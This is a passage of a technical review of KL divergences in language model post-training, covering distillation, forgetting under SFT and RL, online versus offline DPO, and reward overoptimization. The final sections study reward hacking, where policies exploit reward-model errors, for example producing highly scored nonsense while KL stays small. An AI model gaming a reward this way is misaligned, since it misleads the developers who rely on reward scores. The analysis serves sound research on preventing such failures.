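Wu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering appears in language model distillation. The entropy results seem to contradict this, but mostly because they come from a different stage of training. Wu and colleagues based their conclusion on the optimum that forward and reverse KL share, whereas Zucchet and Linderman's student was smaller than its teachers, started far from them and trained for only 800 steps.

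The order of learning that Wu and colleagues observed may help explain the entropy gap. Reverse KL fits the improbable tokens first, and taking probability away from them would lower the student's entropy early in training.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* disagrees with them more directly. It attributes reverse KL's success to mode-seeking, because a small student does better by concentrating on its teacher's main predictions. The drawback is that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the less likely tokens poorly.

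### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher's predictions more certain. The student then learns to make more certain predictions without it, which makes the next version of the teacher more certain too.

Zucchet and Linderman ran this loop with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL. With a Jensen–Shannon divergence halfway between the two KL directions, entropy stayed stable when the teacher was a moving average of recent students, but collapsed when the teacher was always the current student. Accuracy varied by only a few percentage points among the settings that avoided collapse.

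They also trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics for 500 steps, until entropy had leveled off. Entropy ended well above its starting value under forward KL and below it under reverse KL and all three mixtures tested. So longer training doesn't always close the gap between forward and reverse KL. However, these runs did not share a fixed target, because each student had its own teacher.

### Learning new facts

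*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation to fixed demonstrations. The teacher sees the demonstrated answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token distribution at each position of that answer. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on news published after its training data ended and on calls to software tools.

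| Training | New facts | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| SFT | 36.8% | 60.8% |
| Forward KL, demonstrated answers | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| Reverse KL, demonstrated answers | 11.0% | 55.7% |
| Forward KL, student's own answers | 10.3% | 55.7% |

Changing the divergence hurt results about as much as changing the source of the samples. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so its score gaps are uncertain, but the news test has 400 questions and its gaps are very large.

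Reverse KL probably fails on new facts because it only weakly pushes up tokens to which the student gives very low probability. If the teacher gives the right name a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it one in a million and puts the rest on one wrong name, the upward push on the right name's score is 0.9 under forward KL and about 0.000016 under reverse KL.

Training on the student's own answers fails for a different reason. A student that hasn't learned the news writes wrong answers, and the teacher then provides targets for continuing them. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for this method, and none closed the gap on the news questions.

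In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reverse KL gave higher accuracy on mathematics. Their student could already solve many of the problems, so training mostly had to improve its choice among continuations that already had reasonable probability. Reverse KL is better suited to that than to teaching a model a name that was absent from its training data.

### Forgetting under SFT and RL

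Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured how much performance fell on other tasks, which also included mathematics and safety. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RL used GRPO. The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model of each family.

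| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The textbook account implies the opposite, that a mode-covering method should keep old behavior and a mode-seeking one should abandon it. Chen and colleagues used two simulations to explain the discrepancy. The target has an old mode, representing earlier knowledge, and a new mode, representing the new task. They trained until the model's overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

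In the first simulation, the model is a single Gaussian that starts on the old mode. Its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. The drop was smaller under forward KL, as the textbook picture suggests. In the second simulation, the model has two Gaussians, one near the old mode and one somewhere else. Forward KL shifted weight away from the old mode, and the overlap fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate avoided this drop, but the model failed to learn the new mode. Reverse KL moved the second Gaussian onto the new mode and left the old one largely intact. When the new mode was farther away, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting.

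These simulations vary both the divergence and the source of the samples, so their results can't be attributed to the divergence alone. The forward-KL runs used samples only from the new mode, while the reverse-KL runs used samples from the model being trained. Without samples from the old mode, training with forward KL would eventually erase that mode, as in the similar model that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan studied.

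### What protects old abilities

The experiments on language models are better evidence. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Without a penalty there is no tilted policy, so the reverse-KL identity cannot explain why RL preserved old abilities. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little.

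They then kept the SFT loss and changed the data. When the model trained on correct answers it had generated before training, it still forgot a great deal. When it generated new answers at the start of each epoch, it learned about as much as with SFT, or more, and forgot little or nothing. So a forward-KL loss can preserve old abilities if the samples are recent enough.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing four methods on science questions:

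| | Learns from right answers only | Learns from right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's current outputs | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed outputs from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO (a preference method) |

The two methods in the top row caused little forgetting, and the two in the bottom row caused much more. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting. None of the RL runs used a KL penalty.

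### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training protects old abilities because it changes the model less. Across their runs, KL(original ‖ trained), measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image task. In the image task, KL(trained ‖ original) accounted for 93%, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

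In the image task, a network had to label digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were equally correct. SFT on an arbitrary choice of correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused less forgetting than RL. A network trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network forgot roughly as much as the RL-trained network had.

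Under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a yes-or-no reward provably finds the fully correct policy closest to the original model. The proof treats training as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient steps favor nearby policies only approximately, and can end up farther away. In the three-response example, small, exact gradient steps reach a 99% pass rate at a KL of 1.02 nats from the original model, but another policy with the same pass rate is only 0.86 nats away.

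Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned MMLU from its own earlier answers, it lost 14.0 points elsewhere at a KL of 3.0. It lost less, 11.9 points, when it learned from the larger model's answers, even though the KL was higher, at 9.2. The correlation pools tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which could hide a stronger link within each task.

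The two papers also report opposite results for nearly the same target. The filtered model is the closest fully correct policy, so SFT on the model's own correct answers should change it very little. This held for the digit labels but not for the language models, probably because ten labels are easy to cover, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt, and their models could memorize the wording. On Countdown, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model ended at a KL of 797 after SFT on its own answers and 71 after GRPO.

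The experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing the source of the samples alone, because both versions below use self-distillation with forward KL. The general score is the average of five benchmarks unrelated to the training.

| Model | Tool use, demonstrated answers | General score | Tool use, own answers | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 55.7% | 61.7% |
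| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 57.7% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 64.8% | 35.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 61.2% | 63.9% | 59.1% |

Training on their own answers helped the first three models keep their general abilities, but these models also learned much less about using tools. On Qwen3-8B, where the two versions learned about equally well, the one trained on its own answers forgot more. This casts some doubt on how general the benefit is. Zhu and colleagues report the reverse-KL version's scores on the new tasks but not its general scores, so their results don't show whether the divergence also affects forgetting.

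### Why entropy and forgetting can have different causes

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across responses. Forgetting depends more on which responses the model has to learn than on entropy. Two targets can have the same entropy while one requires a much larger change to the model.

The reference model in the three-response example assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two responses are correct. Two possible targets are the filtered model, (0, 0.75, 0.25), and a demonstrator who prefers the rarer correct answer, (0, 0.25, 0.75). Both are always correct and have an entropy of 0.56 nats, but the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.92 nats and the demonstrator's is 1.47. Training on the model's own correct answers leads toward the filtered model, while training on someone else's correct answers can lead toward any policy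 that is always correct.

The divergence acts directly on the next-token distributions from which entropy is computed. Forgetting shows up on other prompts, for which the training loss has no target, so the responses to them change only because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Text from another source contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and SFT strongly raises the probability of each one, even where the difference is only a matter of style. A model's own correct answers contain fewer such tokens, so training on them can improve the new task while changing the model's other behavior less.

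## Why does online RLHF often beat offline DPO?

DPO and RLHF aim at the same tilted policy, but RLHF often produces better models from the same preference data. DPO usually trains offline on a fixed set of response pairs, while RLHF trains online, with the model continually generating new responses and a reward model scoring them. Some researchers attribute the gap to the divergence and others to the source of the samples. Most of the experiments support the second explanation, but the two overlap because changing the samples can also change which divergence a loss minimizes.

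### DPO from the tilted policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Every policy therefore has an implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), for which it is the exact optimum. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. DPO trains the implied reward to predict people's choices by minimizing

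−log σ( β log( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) )

which is the reverse-KL case of f-DPO.

With unlimited comparisons of a pair, the average DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one, so the gap in implied reward equals the gap in true reward. If comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain, they determine every gap. Because probabilities must sum to one, only the tilted policy matches all the gaps. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, people would prefer either good response to the bad one 73% of the time and would be split evenly between the two good ones. The only policy that predicts those preferences is (0.17, 0.62, 0.21). RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons has the same optimum.

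### A response that nobody compared

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the preference data compare only the first two. Suppose also that a model fits the data best when it makes the first response three times as probable as the second.

| Policy | Probabilities | KL to reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.675, 0.225, 0.10) | 0.12 |
| B | (0.15, 0.05, 0.80) | 1.39 |

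Both policies have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities. But policy B usually gives a response that nobody has judged.

A KL penalty measured on the model's own samples distinguishes the two policies, since 80% of B's samples are the third response. Among policies with the 3-to-1 ratio, this KL is lowest when the third response has probability 0.11, which is close to policy A. A forward KL measured on samples from the reference model would also distinguish them (0.13 nats for A and 1.28 for B), but it gives weak protection when the unjudged response is very rare.

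RLHF can go wrong here too, because its reward model was trained without any comparisons involving the third response. If the reward model gives the third response the same reward as the first, RLHF's optimum is (0.64, 0.21, 0.14), which is fairly harmless. Policy B becomes the optimum if the reward model scores the third response 3.2β higher than the first, an error of only about 0.3 at β = 0.1.

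If each response has its own score, a DPO update raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Training from the reference model would then end at (0.68, 0.23, 0.09), near policy A, even though policy B has the same loss.

A real network computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so an update on one pair also changes other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) gives an example with three equally likely responses and only two weights, in which the second response is halfway between the other two. If people prefer the second to the first, the update that favors the second over the first also favors the third over the second. By the time the second is twice as probable as the first, the policy is (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). The preferred response is now less likely than at the start, and only the third response,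 which is not in the data, has become more likely. This is useful if the third response is the best, but harmful if it is bad.

Experiments with language models show the same drop. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) reports that offline DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the preferred responses became more likely in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs of more dissimilar responses.

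### Is DPO mode-covering or mode-seeking?

Two versions of the divergence explanation contradict each other. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) argues that DPO does worse than RL because it minimizes a forward KL. Tajwar and colleagues classify both DPO and RL as mode-seeking, and only offline supervised methods as mode-covering.

Ji and colleagues prove their result for a generalized DPO loss. The loss is the cross-entropy between two distributions over K responses sampled from the reference model. The target distribution is proportional to exp(r/β), and the policy's is proportional to π/π_ref. As K goes to infinity, the gradient of the loss becomes that of KL(π* ‖ π).

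Ordinary DPO trains on pairs of responses labeled with the winner. Its loss is also a forward KL, up to a constant, but between two distributions over the winner of a pair rather than over responses. If policy A is the tilted policy, the forward KL from A to B is 1.15 nats, but DPO gives both policies the same loss on the available comparisons. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary DPO is mode-covering in the way forward KL is.

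The paper's experiments are stronger evidence that the divergence matters, because Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, reverses the KL between the two sets of shares without changing where the responses come from. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those from the SFT model and with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

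| Method | Training responses | Wins against SFT | Wins against preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference data | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference data | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Generalized DPO | SFT model's samples, scored by a reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| EXO | SFT model's samples, scored by a reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| PPO | Current model's samples, scored by a reward model | 77.0% | 52.0% |

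The third and fourth rows use the same kind of samples and target shares, and differ only in the direction of the KL. EXO also beat PPO without online sampling, so fresh samples were not necessary for good results here. The first two rows differ in more than KL direction, because EXO also softens the preference labels. Soft labels set a finite target for the reward gap, while DPO's hard labels keep pushing the gap wider.

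The win rates don't control for how far each model moved from the reference. But on a separate task, writing positive film reviews, EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL. Generalized DPO got worse on that task when K rose from 4 to 8. This fits the theory, since a larger K brings its loss closer to forward KL.

Tajwar and colleagues base their argument on several proofs. The one for RL is the reverse-KL identity, which they extend to on-policy weighted SFT by assuming that this method also maximizes the KL-regularized objective. But when the samples are fresh at every step, weighted SFT becomes a policy gradient, as filtered SFT does. The reward for weighted SFT is then exp(r/β), with no KL penalty.

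For contrastive methods such as DPO, they prove a lemma about one gradient step that raises the log-probability of a preferred response, with or without a term that lowers that of a rejected one. For any preferred response, there is some rejected response for which the gap between the two grows at least as much with the term as without it. The proof is by contradiction. If no such rejected response existed, the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients would be positive for every possible rejected response. But ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, so the average inner product must be zero.

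The lemma guarantees that a suitable rejected response exists, but not that the dataset contains it. It also doesn't describe the shape of the final policy, and Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods do not optimize reverse KL. They call these methods mode-seeking because the probability taken from a response goes mostly to responses the model already favors. If each response has its own score, lowering one score raises the probabilities of the other responses in proportion to their current values, but raising the preferred response's score lowers them in the same proportion. DPO weights the two terms equally, so these effects cancel exactly.

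A further theorem gives conditions under which a step on reverse KL moves probability faster than a step on forward KL, for a model that can match its target. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.3, and their target probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. For a small step size η, reverse KL changes the log-odds between them by 0.54η and forward KL by 0.50η. If both responses instead start at 0.1, reverse KL is slower, with a change of 0.18η against 0.50η. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the current probabilities to be large enough, but almost any long response has a tiny probability.

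Ji and colleagues describe where a limited model ends up, while Tajwar and colleagues describe how quickly training moves probability. Neither group proves what DPO does with a fixed set of preference pairs.

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments provide more evidence about sampling. In one task, shorter responses earned more reward and the ideal length was zero. The researchers trained models on ordinary preference data and on skewed data in which most responses were artificially short.

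| Method | Final length, ordinary data | Final length, skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy weighted SFT | 65.5 | 15.8 |

On-policy DPO labels the current model's samples with a reward model and applies the ordinary DPO loss. Fresh samples helped DPO on the skewed data, although the offline result there has a standard deviation of 14.0. Offline DPO beat PPO in both settings even though PPO also uses fresh samples, so fresh samples alone were not enough for good performance. They made little difference when the ideal length was close to the reference model's average, and mattered more when the best responses were rare under the reference model.

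### What coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues prove a theorem about the uncovered-response problem. They call coverage global if π(y)/π_ref(y) is at most some constant C for every policy and response. This requires the reference model to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Without global coverage, a policy can fit the rewards of all the covered responses almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad. In the proof, the policy's implied reward for each covered response is slightly too low, which frees probability for a response that the reference model never produces. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implied rewards frees 9.5% of the probability. Putting any of it on that response makes the KL from the reference infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

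Ordinary language models give every response nonzero probability, so this exact failure cannot occur. If the reference model produced the extra response once in a trillion samples, raising its probability to 9.5% would contribute about 2.4 nats to the KL. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.24, and the larger danger is that the response may be bad.

RLHF has a better guarantee because it measures the penalty on its own samples. Its optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference model, so if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, then

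KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

Local coverage is therefore enough for RLHF. RLHF's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to the local coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's squared error, while DPO's bound uses the global coverage constant, which is never smaller. However, the KL bound can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, which is enough for a policy to always give a response that the reference model produces once in 485 million samples. Song and colleagues also note that RLHF fails on the same counterexample if its reward model can output unbounded values.

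These worst-case comparisons show that some bad policy fits the DPO data, but not that training will find it. To test the idea in practice, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which combines the DPO loss with a reverse-KL penalty computed on samples from the current model. These samples have no preference labels, so they add no new information about what people prefer.

| Summarization model | Win rate | KL to reference |
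|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Part of the benefit of online training thus seems to come from the penalty alone. HyPO's win rates were still below those of PPO, which also gets rewards for its new samples. The experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of its sample source. Separating them would require a comparison with a forward-KL penalty on the reference model's samples, tuned to the same strength.

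### Testing five explanations

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the online and offline runs use the same loss. It is IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two responses' log-ratios toward a fixed margin c:

( log( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) − c )²

An 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled the data in place of human judges. The offline runs trained directly on these labels. The online runs used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled new pairs of responses from the policy. On four datasets, the online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL from the SFT model and reached higher peak win rates, even though Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline method's settings. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

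| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena conversations |
| The offline responses are poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Slightly better than the SFT model, but still low win rates |
| Offline policies judge pairs less accurately | Compare accuracy with win rate | Separate preference models judge better, but a policy's accuracy does not predict its win rate |
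| The contrastive loss is at fault | Fine-tune only on the winner of each pair | A gap remains, except on Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly |

The first test is the most informative. The shuffled data contain the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither coverage nor better labels can explain why the online run did better. The order matters because, in the online run, the model trains on each response soon after it is generated. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. In another test, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which is the starting point for training.

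When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the winners, training on the shuffled pairs worked as well as online training. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter more for a contrastive loss. This fits the uncovered-response example, since a contrastive loss controls only the ratio within each pair and probability can shift to responses outside the data. In online training, the model soon samples those responses and the preference model evaluates them. Fine-tuning on winners directly raises the winners' probability, which leaves less to shift elsewhere.

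### Fresh samples also change the divergence

Using the same loss does not mean that the online and offline runs minimize the same divergence. When the current model writes both responses, IPO's average gradient is proportional to the gradient of

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − 2c · (probability of beating the current policy)

with the opponent held fixed during the update. To see where the KL comes from, multiply out the squared loss's gradient. The terms that pair one response's log-ratio with the other's gradient average to zero, because the two samples are independent and ∇log π has an average of zero. What remains is the average of log(π/π_ref) ∇log π over the model's samples, which is the gradient of the reverse KL.

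Online IPO is therefore KL-regularized RL, with a reward equal to the response's chance of beating another sample from the current policy. Online DPO is also approximately KL-regularized RL when reward differences are small. With a fixed dataset, the terms generally do not cancel, and the gradient is not that of a reverse KL between distributions over whole responses.

Tang and colleagues' results thus show that fresh samples matter, but they don't rule out an effect of the divergence. Ji and colleagues' results show that the divergence can matter when the samples stay fixed. Running both of their generalized losses on fresh samples too, with the weights corrected for the new source of samples, would help separate the two effects.

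### How fresh do the samples need to be?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of sample age with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its semi-online DPO generates responses with a copy of the model and replaces the copy every 5, 10 or 100 training steps. Online DPO replaces the copy at every step, and offline DPO never replaces it.

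For mathematics, an automatic check marked responses right or wrong, and each pair contained one of each. For general chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses to each prompt. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
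| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new copy every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, samples up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones, within the margin of error. This extends Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. It also means developers can generate many responses in parallel while training continues. In chat, replacing the copy of the model that generates responses only every 100 steps made training unstable, and replacing it every 10 steps gave lower Arena-Hard scores than replacing it every 5.

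The offline pairs also came from the starting model, and the same check or reward model scored them, so poor labels and another model's writing style can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that the age of the samples matters. The choice of loss mattered much less. Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same in mathematics, and each led on one of the chat benchmarks. Combining the two losses made no substantial difference.

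In the mathematics experiments, the entropy of next-token predictions fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO, in every run except offline DPO. The offline result may be misleading because Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the generated responses, and in that run the updated model generated none of them.

The reference model complicates the comparison between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some settings and updated it together with the copy in others. On math tasks, keeping it fixed raised the risk that online DPO would collapse into very short responses. Where they updated the reference, the online model could move further from its starting point than β alone would suggest, while the offline model was still penalized for moving away from the original. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weaker effective KL penalty in online training.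 An online run with a fixed reference and a smaller β would show how much of the gap this explains.

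## Does the KL penalty prevent reward overoptimization?

The KL penalty limits overoptimization but does not prevent it. In RLHF, the responses that people compare usually come from the reference model or a similar one, so the reward model is most reliable on responses of that kind. A policy that moves far from the reference model can produce responses that score highly but people would dislike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, describes the typical result as nonsensical text. Developers hope that a policy with a small KL from the reference model will produce responses that the reward model scores accurately.

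### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring true quality with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. It rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), two formulas fitted the curves:

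best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the RL curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

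Most of the RL runs in Gao et al. had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one gave the policy a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but the same gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. This makes sense, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, and its definition doesn't involve the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. They also found that RL reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

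The 2022 models are old, but later experiments have tested the finding about the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. This is a worse result for the penalty than the 2022 one, because a penalty that works like early stopping should reduce reward hacking when it is strong enough.

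Other experiments are more favorable to the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RL without regularization usually improved only modestly on the SFT model, and that a KL penalty worked fairly well. Penalizing large gradients, which favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, usually worked better, especially with weak reward models. These results are compatible with the early-stopping account, because performance can peak and then decline before training ends when there is no penalty.

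### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also overoptimizes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak KL penalties often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

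The 2022 formula for RL and a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates well, so the data don't show which formula is right. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted the win rate, so a developer could not find the peak by watching them. One likely cause of the decline is DPO's coverage problem.

### How much KL can the preference data support?

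If the penalty mainly determines when to stop, the developer needs to know how much KL to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of preference comparisons, M. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They then prove that a policy with a KL of at most K can gain no more than

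σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β at a KL of K = σ²/(2β²), which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m independent normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more KL cannot bring a further gain. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful KL budget by only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

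To test how the peak gold reward depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They simulated best-of-n and the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 stored responses per prompt, without training a policy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. This is strong evidence that more data brings slowly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root.

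The theory explains why the true reward can plateau, but not why it can decline. In the theory's lower-bound construction, the proxy is the average true reward given everything in the data, so a policy that raises the proxy also raises the true reward on average. A decline requires a reward model that overestimates the reward of unfamiliar responses. The pessimistic reward model mentioned above avoids this by giving such responses low scores, and PPO with that model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

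### A small KL can hide a large error

KL is an average over the policy's responses, so rare responses contribute little to it. Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. A policy that produces the nonsense 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has an average reward about 10 higher. Its KL is

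0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats

A developer monitoring the KL would hardly notice. At 5 nats, the policy could produce the nonsense 41% of the time.

The chi-squared divergence between the same two distributions is about 100 with the generator (t − 1)², or 50 with the halved version. The nonsense has become 10,000 times as probable, and chi-squared weights each unit of probability moved by roughly that ratio, while KL weights it by the ratio's logarithm, 9.2.

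The difference has a large effect on the optimal policy. Suppose half of the ordinary responses deserve a reward of 1 and half deserve 0. With the halved chi-squared penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy produces nonsense 0.1% of the time and produces the better ordinary responses three times as often as the worse ones. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it produces almost nothing but nonsense. Holding the nonsense to 0.1% would take a β of about 145, and the policy would then produce the better ordinary responses only 1.007 times as often as the worse ones.

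A short training run might never sample the nonsense. But a million samples is not many for a large run, and training on similar responses could make the nonsense more likely before the model ever produces it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this kind of example into a theorem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

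e^(sx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward M and any KL limit ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε.

The proof chooses a high threshold t and moves probability c/t onto responses with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, and the KL is at most about

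(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) )

For a heavy tail, this KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. If P(reward > t) = 1/t², then t = 1,000 and c = 10 give the nonsense example, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the policy needs to produce an extreme response only once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is 0.00015 nats.

If the reward has a light tail under the reference policy, a large gain in mean reward requires a large KL. With an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the mean reward by 10 requires a KL of at least 7.6 nats. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same increase requires at least 50 nats.

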